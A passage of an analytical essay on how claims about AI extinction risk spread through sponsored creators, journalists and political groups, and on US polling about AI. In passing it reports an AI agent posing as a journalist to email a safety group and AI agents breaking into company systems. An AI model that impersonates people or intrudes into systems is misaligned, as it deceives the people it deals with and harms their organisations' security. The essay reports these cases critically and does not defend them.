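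This distinction is useful, but it fits AI extinction badly. We trust the makers of *Sesame Street* with a grant for teaching the alphabet because the material is undisputed. The same is true of explaining how a language model works. But a teacher who tells viewers how likely AI is to kill them has to judge between experts who disagree, and is doing Hossenfelder's job whether or not the channel calls itself educational. American public television also names its funders on air, whereas Strahle's followers were not told who the funders were.

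### Disclosure, control and money

The safety groups do better on disclosure. The Future of Life Institute makes it a condition of its grants, and critics of SciShow knew who the sponsor was. Strahle's label at least told her followers that someone had paid. Most of Urban Legend's posts lacked even that, and a reader who recognised one as an advertisement would still have had to guess the client. But a rule on the institute's website doesn't show that creators follow it. Nobody has checked the institute's 30 projects as Dowdell checked Urban Legend's links, so the comparison is partly between the safety groups' rules and the other side's conduct.

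Funders' control over scripts varies within each camp as well as between them. Build American AI provides sample lines and Protect What's Human provides a common framework, and both use creators whom audiences like for being ordinary to deliver a client's message. The accelerator and the fellowship leave creators much more freedom. Urban Legend pays creators by the click, so whatever the wording, they earn more when they make people angry or curious enough to follow a link.

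Both camps have money to spend. BlueDot's apparent $40,000 a video is eight times Build American AI's $5,000, though a researched YouTube video takes far more work than a minute on TikTok. In April Leading the Future said it had $51 million available, but that also had to pay for election campaigns, and WIRED gives no total for spending on influencers. Sometimes a campaign mainly provides advice rather than money. *Scaling AI safety awareness via content creators*, from another safety group, CeSIA, says that the group advised YouTubers on their videos, one of which drew over 4 million views, and asks for enough to pay one person for three to six months. Such advice may influence a video as much as a fee does, and creators are less likely to mention it.

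### Green and ChatGPT

Green's own credibility suffered in the summer of 2026 for a reason unrelated to sponsors. Viewers noticed that he had said "I appreciate the pushback" in a video, a phrase chatbots often use, and some concluded that a chatbot had written his script. He replied that he had said it spontaneously to a guest, but that he had used ChatGPT to research the video. *‘I’m mortified’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports his apology that August. Green wrote that he had relied "too heavily on AI as a research aid", which had kept him from finding his own way into a subject, and that he had worked so fast that his process wasn't clear even to him. He said he would pause his personal channel and two daily word puzzles.

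The apology gives no reason to think that ChatGPT influenced the previous year's SciShow episode or that the episode's facts were wrong. It does weaken the defence that an honest presenter of sponsored videos will check what a sponsor supplies. Green seems to be honest, yet he admitted that he had lost track of where his understanding came from. According to Scientific American's *Science YouTuber Hank Green used AI to research his videos*, a chatbot that finds and summarises papers can start shaping a communicator's view of a subject before they begin explaining it. A sponsor's briefing can do the same, and when the subject is AI, the chatbot also comes from a company with an interest in the answer.

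Other communicators told Scientific American how they deal with this. Raven Baxter, a molecular biologist, prefers to ask other scientists about topics outside her expertise. That works well for most of science, but a video-maker who wants an expert on AI risk will often end up talking to someone at an AI company or safety group. Joe Hanson, who presents a science series for American public television, has used AI to get through complicated material. He called the audience's trust "our currency" and said communicators should be open about what they do and let viewers' reactions decide what is acceptable.

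Viewers can react only to what they notice. Green's viewers found out about his research methods through a phrase that he says he came up with himself. An undisclosed payment might have left them no clue.

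## How a criticism passes between creators, journalists and political groups

Viewers who can't tell who paid for a video usually can't tell where its arguments came from either. A criticism of longtermism may have passed through an essay, a blog and a newspaper column before a presenter reads it aloud, with each writer cutting some parts and adding others. A connection between two authors counts as documented if the later one names, quotes or links to the earlier one. If one only said something similar after the other, the connection is an inference.

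### From Torres's essays to YouTube

The first step came on 2 August 2021, when a member of MetaFilter, a link-sharing and discussion site, posted Torres's Current Affairs essay. The post quoted one sentence from the essay, about "so-called rationalists" whose "disturbing secular religion" serves elites. The post didn't indicate that Torres also believes we have duties to future people, and one reader looked for "a more leftist body of thinking" about future generations.

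The discussion ran to 81 comments, some of which improved on the essay. One member, who worked in industrial research, explained how easily people invent small probabilities. This person could say a project raised the chance of success by 0.05 per cent to get it approved, or by 0.01 per cent to stop it. This is a sharper objection than calling longtermism a religion, because nobody can check a change of a millionth of a percentage point. A more popular comment demanded the reader's wallet, arguing that spending the money on fancy ice cream might one day lead to a benevolent AI. Another member then noticed that Bostrom had written about the same problem, known as Pascal's mugging, which came from the people the critics were criticising.

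In late 2022, the biologist PZ Myers passed on a different article by Torres in a blog post, *Longtermists are an existential risk*. The post quotes Torres, so this link is also documented, though it doesn't go back to the 2021 essays. The quotation concerns a passage on extreme warming in MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, which gives his "best guess" that even fifteen degrees of warming wouldn't be lethal to crops in most regions. Myers told his readers that MacAskill thought such a rise "would be acceptable", and one of them concluded that longtermists were perfectly happy for billions of people to die. MacAskill may well be wrong about crops, but he was estimating whether they would survive and didn't say he would accept such warming.

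Myers also passed on more useful comments from two researchers Torres had consulted. Timothy Lenton, a climate scientist at Exeter, called the passage "complete nonsense". Luke Kemp said that a rise of ten degrees would probably displace billions of people. Kemp worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so some of the best evidence against MacAskill came from another researcher who studies how civilisation might end.

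For podcasts, there is more evidence of links between people than of arguments passing between them. Torres wrote the TESCREAL paper with Gebru, and Hanna works at Gebru's institute. Ideas probably spread through these links, but Bender and Hanna could have reached their objections to Sanders's panel without reading Torres.

The link between Torres and Hossenfelder's video is also an inference. She used some old papers by Bostrom, as Torres had, but anybody who looked up longtermism could have found them. The newspaper columnists she read aloud may have taken their complaints from Torres, or from each other. Thorn's link to Torres is documented, because she named Torres in her video. She had also read the movement's books, which is probably why she passed on most of Torres's claims more accurately than Myers did.

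In *Could AI-Assisted Hackers Shut Down the Internet?*, Torres (2026) promises an account of how effective altruism "is taking over the world", but begins by warning of a "potentially catastrophic" wave of AI-enabled hacking. People who cite Torres against warnings about AI seldom mention that Torres also gives such warnings.

### From a map of donors to the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, posted on X that public distrust of AI was the product of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". He cited Weiss-Blatt's research mapping AI risk groups. In *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, the Fortune reporter Eva Roytburg (2025) set out his claims alongside replies from the people he accused.

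Sacks probably didn't get the idea from Weiss-Blatt. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reported that a month earlier, Sacks and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had separately alleged that some safety advocates were serving themselves or billionaires behind the scenes. Safety groups called this an attempt to intimidate critics. Weiss-Blatt's map supported Sacks's existing suspicion with a list of names and a total of more than $1 billion.

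Sacks also called the total "propaganda money", although it includes money for technical research, and said it had bought a global publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. As evidence that the campaign had worked, he cited a poll in which 83 per cent of respondents in China, but only 39 per cent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. But the two countries differ in many ways besides what Moskovitz has funded, including how freely newspapers can criticise a technology that the government promotes. To support his claim, Sacks would have needed to show that Americans became more distrustful where or when the money was spent.

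Sacks's claim that donors had manufactured public opinion wasn't entirely his own. Weiss-Blatt had called the network an "inflated ecosystem" and a "top down" movement, not a grassroots one. Matthew Adelstein, a 21-year-old student who writes about effective altruism, replied that the hundreds of groups on her map use similar language but don't necessarily coordinate. He also said that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, not the dangers the billionaires talk about. This is a good answer to Sacks, because people persuaded by a campaign about extinction should be afraid of extinction. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson said only that leaders across the political spectrum recognised AI's risks and that the organisation supported nonpartisan work on them, which didn't answer the complaint about how much it spends.

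The headline on Roytburg's article recast the post's accusation as a "$1 billion plot" to "brainwash you". The headline was mocking Sacks, but someone who read only that would see the accusation without any of the replies.

### September 2026

Hossenfelder's video about the money she had refused appeared on 5 September 2026. The next day Worrall reposted it on Watts Up With That, a site that disputes mainstream climate science and calls itself the world's most viewed on global warming. He kept her title and added a line about "murky motives, politics, underhand tactics". By Huxiu's account, Hossenfelder also described payments for optimism about AI, but her title leaves them out. The title therefore already suited the site's readers, who suspect that scientists exaggerate dangers for money, and Worrall had no need to change it.

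On 15 September Huxiu gave Chinese readers both halves of the story but made other changes. Its translation of the title suggests that somebody paid her, though the article says she refused the offer. From this one offer, Huxiu concludes that much of the anxiety in people's feeds has a budget and a purpose from the start. It also credits Edward Bernays, a pioneer of public relations, with a 1920s campaign in which 75,000 volunteers read out uniform speeches, but those volunteers actually worked for the American government during the First World War.

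The Philadelphia Inquirer had already carried a report in April that safety groups were courting creators. It named the hosts of Veritasium, a science channel with more than 20 million subscribers, among those approached. Hossenfelder added a first-person story in which she was tempted and said no.

A much bigger story began three days after her video, when *The Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive about Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, according to The Daily Wire. Coxon wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that this was correct. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger also said the company had no plan yet.

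Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that the post had over 110 million views on 9 September, and it had 173 million by the 25th. X counts a view when a post appears on somebody's screen, so many fewer people will have read it to the end. The short version left out part of Coxon's argument. In an interview carried by the Minnesota public broadcaster TPT, the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Amrith Ramkumar explained that Coxon had joined Anthropic for its reputation on safety and concluded that no private company could do this work safely, because of competition and the race with China. He wanted government to step in, whereas the line about "gambling with our lives" sounds more like a complaint about two reckless employers.

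Taylor Lorenz, who had exposed Build American AI's influencer campaign in May, accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". She wanted proof of specific negligence that somebody could correct, and thought general alarm would produce "terrible policy". Ian Krietzberg of Puck News likewise said Coxon had revealed nothing new about either company. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, agreed that the post needed more evidence, but noted that Coxon had given up his Anthropic shares and might make it easier for colleagues to speak.

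Lorenz's objection is sound on the question of negligence, because readers can't tell from the post which decision was reckless or who made it. But Coxon also made a claim about what people at the companies believe, and Hubinger, who still worked there, confirmed it by putting the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. His reply is evidence that the belief is held, but doesn't show that his estimate is right.

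Ben Goertzel, who has spent much of his career trying to build artificial general intelligence, took Coxon's story at face value at first, but then his son looked into it. Goertzel (2026) says in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* that Coxon had belonged to the effective altruism movement before he trained a large model. His evidence includes a $20,159 scholarship that Coxon received in 2022 from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. He takes that figure from the Capital Research Center and admits it is "online gossip" by now. He infers that Coxon joined the companies to change them from within and timed his exit for the greatest effect.

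If Goertzel is right about the scholarship, Coxon feared AI before he joined a laboratory, which makes his testimony less surprising and weaker evidence than that of someone alarmed by the work itself. The plan is much harder to establish, because Goertzel himself says that Coxon left two months before his shares vested and grants that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt".

Nine days later the technology publication Pirate Wires alleged on X that the public relations firm DEY., which represents many prominent safety advocates, had booked Coxon's interviews, although he had said he wasn't working with any outside organisation. Pirate Wires' *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (2026) relies on unnamed sources, one of whom said the firm had also booked Soares in advance for the same days. A member of the conservative message board Free Republic reposted it within hours.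 If the sources are right, Coxon misled people about who was helping him, but having a publicist doesn't show that his claims are false.

Critics on the right soon linked AI safety to an older target. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) likens it to the "censorship industry", its term for the researchers and officials who worked on disinformation on social media. It names one safety researcher who had been a fellow of the German Marshall Fund. It also attacks METR on two grounds unrelated to whether METR measures AI models accurately: its chief executive has advocated open borders, and it works with RAND, which gets more than half its money from the federal government.

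On the left, the news site Zeteo published an essay by Soares and, a day later, one by Paris Marx, a technology critic with a popular podcast. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, Marx (2026) argues that stories of rogue AI win press coverage and impress investors, and that the greater threat is the damage the companies do to the environment. Talking Points Memo, a general political site, took up the subject of Torres's essays five years after they appeared, in *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*. The site's founder found it "quite challenging to make sense of this roiling debate".

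Hossenfelder's video came out just before this backlash, and both are about staged fear, but the timing doesn't show that Coxon's critics took anything from the video. Sacks had already been saying much the same for almost a year.

### Counting the backlash

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Tyler Johnston (2026) describes using AI tools and targeted keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts that were promoting the case against AI safety. Johnston sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, which included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR, and arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. All nine were long-standing, and all spiked after Coxon resigned and after Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace.

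Johnston interprets the most active accounts as an overlapping network with ties to the White House, the AI industry and political operatives. Johnston names two industry-affiliated advocacy groups, Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, along with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the group Alliance for the Future, and the *All-In* podcast, which has ties to Innovation Council Action and the White House. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* separately reports that Innovation Council Action had Sacks's blessing and planned to spend over $100 million on Republicans in the midterm elections. That figure is an election budget, so it doesn't show what anyone paid for tweets.

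Johnston acknowledges that some of the most frequent posters had no known ties to the industry. They include the commentators Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, who calls himself the "Health Ranger", and a few people on the left, such as Jim Stewartson, who think safety fears are industry hype. Johnston also accepts that well-funded groups are working hard to publicise AI risk and deserve scepticism. Johnston's Midas Project, which published the study, is a party to this dispute.

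The study is better evidence about who was most vocal than about where the hostility came from. Johnston began with posts that attacked AI safety and then looked at who had written them, so the sample can't show what share of public scepticism came from those accounts. Keyword searches also favour people who use stock phrases, so they easily find a political operative who writes "doomer cult" every day but may miss an engineer who just says that Coxon is wrong. The counts depend on AI tools to recognise sarcasm and to notice when somebody quotes an attack in order to reject it.

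To map the wider discussion of AI on X, one effective altruist ranked accounts by how much authority they had among others, took up to 1,000 recent tweets from each of the top 740 or so, and had AI summarise and group the account holders' opinions. This sample misses obscure accounts, but because it doesn't start from hostile posts, it could show how common hostility is among influential people.

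A simultaneous spike in posts isn't enough to show coordination either, since thousands of strangers will post about the same news on the same day. Payment records or shared drafts would be much stronger evidence. The tracking links that Model Republic published in November are evidence of that kind for some influencers. Anyone could compare the 80 names there with Johnston's accounts, and each match would help document a connection that is now only inferred.

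Safety groups pass on their allies' findings in much the same way. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* describes an email the protest group received in February from a journalist called Michael Chen about "escalating anti-AI radicalism". Model Republic later reported that Chen was an AI agent. PauseAI has first-hand knowledge of the email, but it relies on Model Republic for the claim that the trail of ownership "appears to lead back to OpenAI".

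### Why some versions travel further

Money partly explains how a criticism spreads. YouTube and X share advertising revenue, so creators earn more from a version of a criticism that more people watch, whether or not it is more accurate. Urban Legend pays influencers directly for clicks. Both arrangements reward people who say nothing false but leave out qualifications that would have made viewers scroll past.

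Titles matter for the same reason. According to a profile by the physics site FirstPrinciples, Hossenfelder knows that her titles are provocative and hopes they will make viewers, including physicists, face difficult truths. She was using such titles before she said anything about AI. Spartz, on the other side, did the same when he replaced "blackmail" with "murder".

People are also more likely to repeat a short phrase intact than an argument. "Secular religion", "Doomer Industrial Complex" and "gambling with our lives" each fit in a headline and make sense to someone who has read nothing else. Qualifications usually take another sentence, and people drop them, as they did with MacAskill's "best guess".

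Some criticisms spread because people who agree on little else can use them. Critics on the left and right can cite the same donors, the left to say that billionaires fund talk of extinction to protect their companies, and the right to say that they fund it to give liberals control of technology. Foundation for Freedom Online was suspicious of RAND because it took government money, and Marshall was suspicious because it cited longtermists. The two accounts of the donors' motives can't both be the main explanation, but hardly anyone has to hear them together. The right isn't united behind its account. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes AI as a particularly strong source of conflict between Trump's populist supporters and technologists such as Sacks.

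Timing explains the spread of Coxon's post better than any of this. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares his post with earlier ones that said nearly the same thing. Leike's post about resigning from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's about resigning from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million in two days. By September, people were angry about data centres and had heard about AI agents breaking into other companies' systems, and a senior colleague publicly agreed with Coxon.

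Lichtenberg also draws on research into how beliefs spread. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describe an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible each time they hear it and so repeat it more, whatever the evidence. In an information cascade, people see that many others have accepted a claim and reasonably stop relying on their own judgement. Something as trivial as which account shared a post first can start one. Both kinds of cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so Coxon's 173 million views don't make him more credible than Sharma.

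The same reasoning applies to the critics. When a person hears from a podcast, a blog and a senator that AI safety is a billionaires' plot, all three may be relying on Weiss-Blatt's map. But neither theory is specific to YouTube, where recommendations and subscriptions also affect what people see. To test either theory there, researchers would need to know how many people watched a video such as Hossenfelder's, how they arrived at it and what they watched next.

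### Whether to answer the critics

Effective altruists disagree about how to respond to such videos. One listed what they saw as tricks in Hossenfelder's video, such as repeating columnists' nastiest lines and setting longtermists against other effective altruists, but still thought some of its arguments deserved a serious answer. The member who had emailed other critics without getting a reply was less hopeful that a conversation was possible.

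A written reply to a criticism can partly persuade other people even if the critic never reads it, as long as someone shares it where the criticism is being discussed. In the 2021 MetaFilter discussion, the longtermist who objected that Torres was generalising from a few people also shared a reply from the EA Forum. Another member thanked them for it and accepted that longtermists might well have dealt with several of Torres's complaints, but still thought Bostrom represented the movement.

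The argument for not answering critics is that a reply gives them more publicity. Something like the reverse happened when corbin shared Brown's attack on the science channels because it was "fully in line with what we normally post here", and added that the video had brought another channel, Siliconversations, to their attention. But silence would hardly have helped against Sacks or against Coxon's critics, who already had huge audiences. Adelstein answered with a joke, telling Roytburg that he would like to see a cult dedicated to "doing altruism effectively and saving 50,000 lives a year". The joke is short enough for a headline, like "doomer cult", but it defends the movement's charity and not its views on AI.

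Others would rather change how the movement presents itself. One writer on the EA Forum argued in 2026 that it should not open with extinction. About 300 people came to what the writer called the world's largest AI safety protest, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town got over 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. Signing a petition is easier than going to a march, so the numbers exaggerate the difference in support, but the residents also had a specific demand and someone local to take it to. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes Erik Hoel, who in 2023 urged safety advocates to copy climate activists' method, which he summed up as "panic, lobbying, and outrage".

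That advice would help critics who say that safety groups manufacture fear. Some people worried about AI also dislike such methods. One of them refused to recommend a video on AI risk because it used misleading claims and frightening footage to persuade viewers, techniques that they said work just as well for a false conclusion. They accepted that public communication has to give up some accuracy to be understood, and didn't want to argue about whether the video should exist.

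## What surveys and experiments show about public opinion

Few people have heard of effective altruism, which matters when deciding whether to answer its critics. Roughly one in a hundred adults in the United States can explain what it is. Far more people worry about AI, so most of those who worry have never knowingly encountered the movement that critics blame for their concern.

### How many people know the name

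Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to the effective altruism movement, surveyed about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025 and weighted the answers to match the population. It asked respondents which terms on a list they had heard of. Those who picked effective altruism and thought they had at least a basic understanding of it then had to explain it. Rethink Priorities estimated that 12 per cent of adults would claim to have heard of effective altruism, but that only 1 to 2 per cent could allude to its ideas and under 1 per cent could describe any of them clearly.

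The list also contained an invented term, "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which 8 per cent of respondents claimed to know, while 5 per cent claimed to know longtermism. MacAskill and Bostrom were each recognised by 1 to 2 per cent, about the same as another fictitious entry.

FTX's collapse doesn't seem to have made effective altruism much better known. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA* compares surveys from before and after the collapse. In 2022, 19 per cent of 6,130 respondents said they had heard of effective altruism, and an estimated 2.6 per cent passed the strictest check of whether they had. In October 2023, around the start of Bankman-Fried's trial, an estimated 16 per cent of Americans would have said they had heard of it, and 3 per cent or 1 per cent would have passed a check, depending on how strict it was. *Pulse 2024* also found no reliable rise, though a small one would be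 hard to detect at such low levels. By 2025 a fifth of Americans recognised Bankman-Fried's name, so most people who had heard of him couldn't describe the philosophy he promoted.

The 2023 comparison was a response to a YouGov poll that asked 1,000 people whether they were familiar with effective altruism. Twenty-two per cent said yes, and 81 per cent of those approved of it. But some may have said yes because they didn't want to seem ignorant, or because "effective" and "altruism" are both ordinary words. If most of those who said yes couldn't have explained the term, their approval mainly shows that they liked the sound of it.

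### What people think of the movement

In 2025, between 65 and 70 per cent of the respondents who passed the checks felt at least slightly positive about effective altruism, and between 20 and 28 per cent felt negative. Rethink Priorities found no reliable difference from its previous survey, which ran from July to September 2024. But only one per cent of the 5,600 respondents, or 56 people, passed the checks, so a modest change could easily have gone unnoticed.

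People who had heard of FTX rated effective altruism about a point lower than those who hadn't. The fraud may have lowered their opinion of it, but people who follow financial news may also differ from others in ways that affect how they feel about the movement.

At the end of the survey, respondents who hadn't heard of effective altruism read a short description and gave their reaction. Fifty-seven per cent responded positively, 36 per cent were neutral and 7 per cent negative. The description referred to using "reasoning and evidence" to do good, used comparing charities as its example, and mentioned AI only in its last few words. It left out FTX, rich donors and the ranking of future people against present ones. The question therefore tested reactions to effective altruism as the movement presents itself. An equally short description by Hossenfelder or Torres would probably produce a different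 result.

Positive reactions to the description had fallen slightly since 2024, most among Republicans, older people and those with less education. The survey ended more than six months before Sacks attacked the "Doomer Industrial Complex", so his attack can't explain the fall, and the survey can't show how the arguments of late 2025 and 2026 affected the movement's image.

### What Americans think about AI

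In February, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults whether AI was advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace. Sixty-three per cent said too quickly and 2 per cent said too slowly (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). The Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked 2,140 adults a similar question in late September, and 64 per cent said too fast (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). The share was 76 per cent among Democrats and 54 per cent among Republicans.

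The AI break-ins and Coxon's post came between these two polls, yet the main figure rose by only one point. The comparison is rough, because 16 per cent said they weren't sure in Pew's poll, while the three substantive answers in the later one add up to 99 per cent by Ortutay and Sanders's figures. Quinnipiac University Poll provides a better comparison because it asked the same question twice. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which it published on 30 September, found that 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March.

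Opinion of AI has worsened more among young adults than among older adults. In 2026, Gallup found that 47 per cent of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 36 per cent in 2025 and 27 per cent in 2024. Young adults use chatbots more than older adults do, so unfamiliarity is a poor explanation for the change.

Polls also find widespread concern about human extinction. In Quinnipiac University Poll's September survey, 73 per cent of adults were very concerned (38 per cent) or somewhat concerned (35 per cent) that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The phrase "could potentially" covers even unlikely threats. Asked which worried them more, 52 per cent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose AI agents acting by themselves. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported the same month that most Americans worried about AI models acting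 on their own to harm people, and wanted to slow development but not stop it.

Far fewer people think of AI without a prompt. Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports a survey of 300 people on Prolific, a site that pays participants, who were asked to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century. Respondents counted as aware if they listed AI, robots or computers. Even if the sample were random, the true figure could be anywhere from about 19 to 29 per cent, and people who sign up for paid online studies aren't a random sample. "Aware" is also the wrong word, because someone who knows the argument well but thinks nuclear war, a pandemic and an asteroid are likelier would count as unaware.

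### Suspicion of companies and support for rules

Much of the public already agrees with one of the critics' main complaints. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a July survey of 1,690 adults, found that 43 per cent thought industry-drafted rules were designed mainly to benefit the companies, while 9 per cent thought they were mainly to protect the public. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

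These suspicions haven't turned people against regulation. In the July survey, 89 per cent wanted the law to make companies disclose the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems. Even if the other 11 per cent were all among the 43 per cent who suspected industry-drafted rules, about three-quarters of that group would still have supported disclosure. Someone can believe that companies are trying to capture the regulator and conclude that the regulator should be tougher.

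Other polls with differently worded questions found similar results. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that support for more regulation was 66 per cent in October, up six points from December 2025, and that opposition was low in both parties. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that 65 per cent of Americans thought the government had done too little.

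A question that mentions only a policy's benefits will exaggerate support, so polls that also state a drawback are more useful. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports that 80 per cent of adults in 2025 wanted to keep safety and data security rules even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 per cent put speed first. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 1,007 likely voters read the case against each option before choosing. They preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78 to 8 per cent, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66 to 21. The institute campaigns for regulation and wrote the opposing arguments, but its 78 to 8 result is close to the 2025 one. The drawback in both polls is slower AI development, which many respondents may not see as a drawback. Neither poll included a question about accepting a financial cost,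 such as a smaller pension or a higher electricity bill.

People are less sure who should regulate AI. In February, 67 per cent of respondents told Pew Research Center that they had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively, up from 62 per cent in 2024. Navigator Research found that Americans most trusted independent experts from outside both government and the industry. The argument over which experts are independent, and who paid them, therefore matters more than it would if people trusted officials to regulate AI.

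### High agreement, low priority

Gallup has long asked Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* shows that in September 2026, 1 per cent of respondents named the advance of computers or technology, while 30 per cent named the government or poor leadership and 13 per cent named inflation. Gallup has no separate category for AI, so it might have counted answers about losing work to AI under unemployment, but that category also received only 1 per cent. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were voters' top priorities a month later.

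Seventy-three per cent of people can fear for human survival while 1 per cent name technology as the main problem, because the two questions measure different things. Someone who tells a pollster they are concerned about AI can also be concerned about everything else, whereas Gallup asks people to name the main problem. Respondents may give more than one answer, but they give about 1.3 on average. If every American considered AI the nation's fifth most serious problem, all of them could honestly say they were very concerned about it, and hardly any would mention it to Gallup.

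People's answers also depend on how soon a problem affects them and whether they think the government can prevent it. A family that can't pay for petrol this week has a reason to mention prices first, even if it thinks extinction would be far worse. Someone who sees no way for the government to prevent a disaster may not think of it as a political problem.

*US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* found in 2023 that most Americans supported the statement ranking extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but similarly warned that they wouldn't necessarily support the policies needed to make it that high a priority. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours still saw this as the movement's problem in November 2026. He wrote in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (Wiblin, 2026) that large majorities already thought AI was advancing dangerously fast, but that "it isn't yet extremely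 important to them". He also thinks opinion is shifting rapidly. The rise in support for regulation fits that view, but the answers on harm and good don't, because they barely moved between March and September.

People don't often mention AI when they say what troubles them most, which is awkward for both camps. It counts against Sacks's allegation that safety groups' donors had bought a national panic. It also means safety groups can't treat 86 per cent support for independent standards as a popular demand, since a politician who ignores AI may disappoint a large majority but lose very few votes.

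### Which messages prompt people to act

The Seismic Foundation, which works to engage the public on AI, tested whether extinction is a good subject for a campaign. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes an online survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Each person saw each message about three times on average.

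Jobs was the strongest theme, children also did well, and existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The researchers wanted to know which messages would get someone to sign a petition or contact a representative, so the results don't rank what people fear. The same paper reports concern about losing control of AI at around 60 per cent. The method made people choose between messages, so one theme had to finish last even if people found all six persuasive. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said on each theme. One message about an AI therapist who made the speaker doubt reality pulled down the mental health average, and a better message about extinction might have raised that theme's average.

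Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for the result: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage more with things that have happened to them or could. All are plausible, but the message test didn't show which of them were right. They also report a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, in which respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. The writers take extinction seriously and want the public to act, so they had little reason to hope their own side's starkest message would fail.

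Their result supports part of the critics' argument, that present harms matter more to ordinary people. It is not evidence that warnings of extinction make people care less about those harms, and Hoes and Gilardi found in experiments that such warnings don't.

### Does it matter who is speaking?

Critics who tell an audience that a billionaire paid for a warning, or that the speaker belongs to a "doomer cult", are trying to reduce trust in the speaker. Psychologists have studied how such claims affect trust for decades, mostly on topics other than AI.

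In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951), Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students articles on questions such as whether atomic submarines were feasible. They told some students that the source was the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and others that it was the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. At first the trusted sources changed many more minds. A month later the difference had disappeared, apparently because students remembered the claims better than their sources. Later researchers could reproduce this delayed effect only under certain conditions. If it applies to AI, viewers who discount a video because ControlAI sponsored it may later come to believe it, and viewers who know that a comedian isn't an authority on charities may forget that the criticism came from a comedian.

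The source of funding has a clearer effect. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues, in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), showed doctors summaries of invented drug trials. Doctors had less confidence in a trial when the summary named a drug company as the funder, even if the trial was well designed. This probably carries over to a video paid for by an AI company. It is less certain for one funded by a philanthropist, who doesn't profit when viewers believe it. Viewers may rely on the funder's name even more than doctors do, because doctors can examine a trial's design, and most viewers have nothing comparable to examine in a forecast about superintelligence.

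Group labels can outweigh a policy's content altogether. Geoffrey Cohen's *Party over Policy* (2003) describes experiments in which American students read about either a generous or a harsh welfare policy and learned which party supported it. Liberals and conservatives mostly backed whatever their own party backed. But a label only influences people who recognise it. About 99 per cent of Americans don't know what "effective altruist" means, so revealing that Coxon was one should have little effect on them by itself. "Billionaire" and "woke" are familiar terms, which may be why Sacks's version of the criticism was easier for a general audience to use than Torres's.

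Party labels could still strongly influence public opinion on AI, because the parties haven't yet taken fixed sides. Labow reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans want the government to keep AI under human control, and that 39 per cent of adults trust neither party to handle the technology well. Cohen's results suggest that if one party's leaders adopted the case against AI safety, many of their voters would too.

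*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026 before and after they heard arguments about extinction from AI. The researchers asked how likely people thought extinction was, how confident they were and how much priority it deserved, and compared newcomers with people who already knew the subject. Attending a talk resembles watching a video more than reading a headline does. But the audience had chosen to come and was already very worried before the talk, and the survey didn't test the critics' arguments or the effect of learning who is paying the speaker.

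### How many minds one video can change

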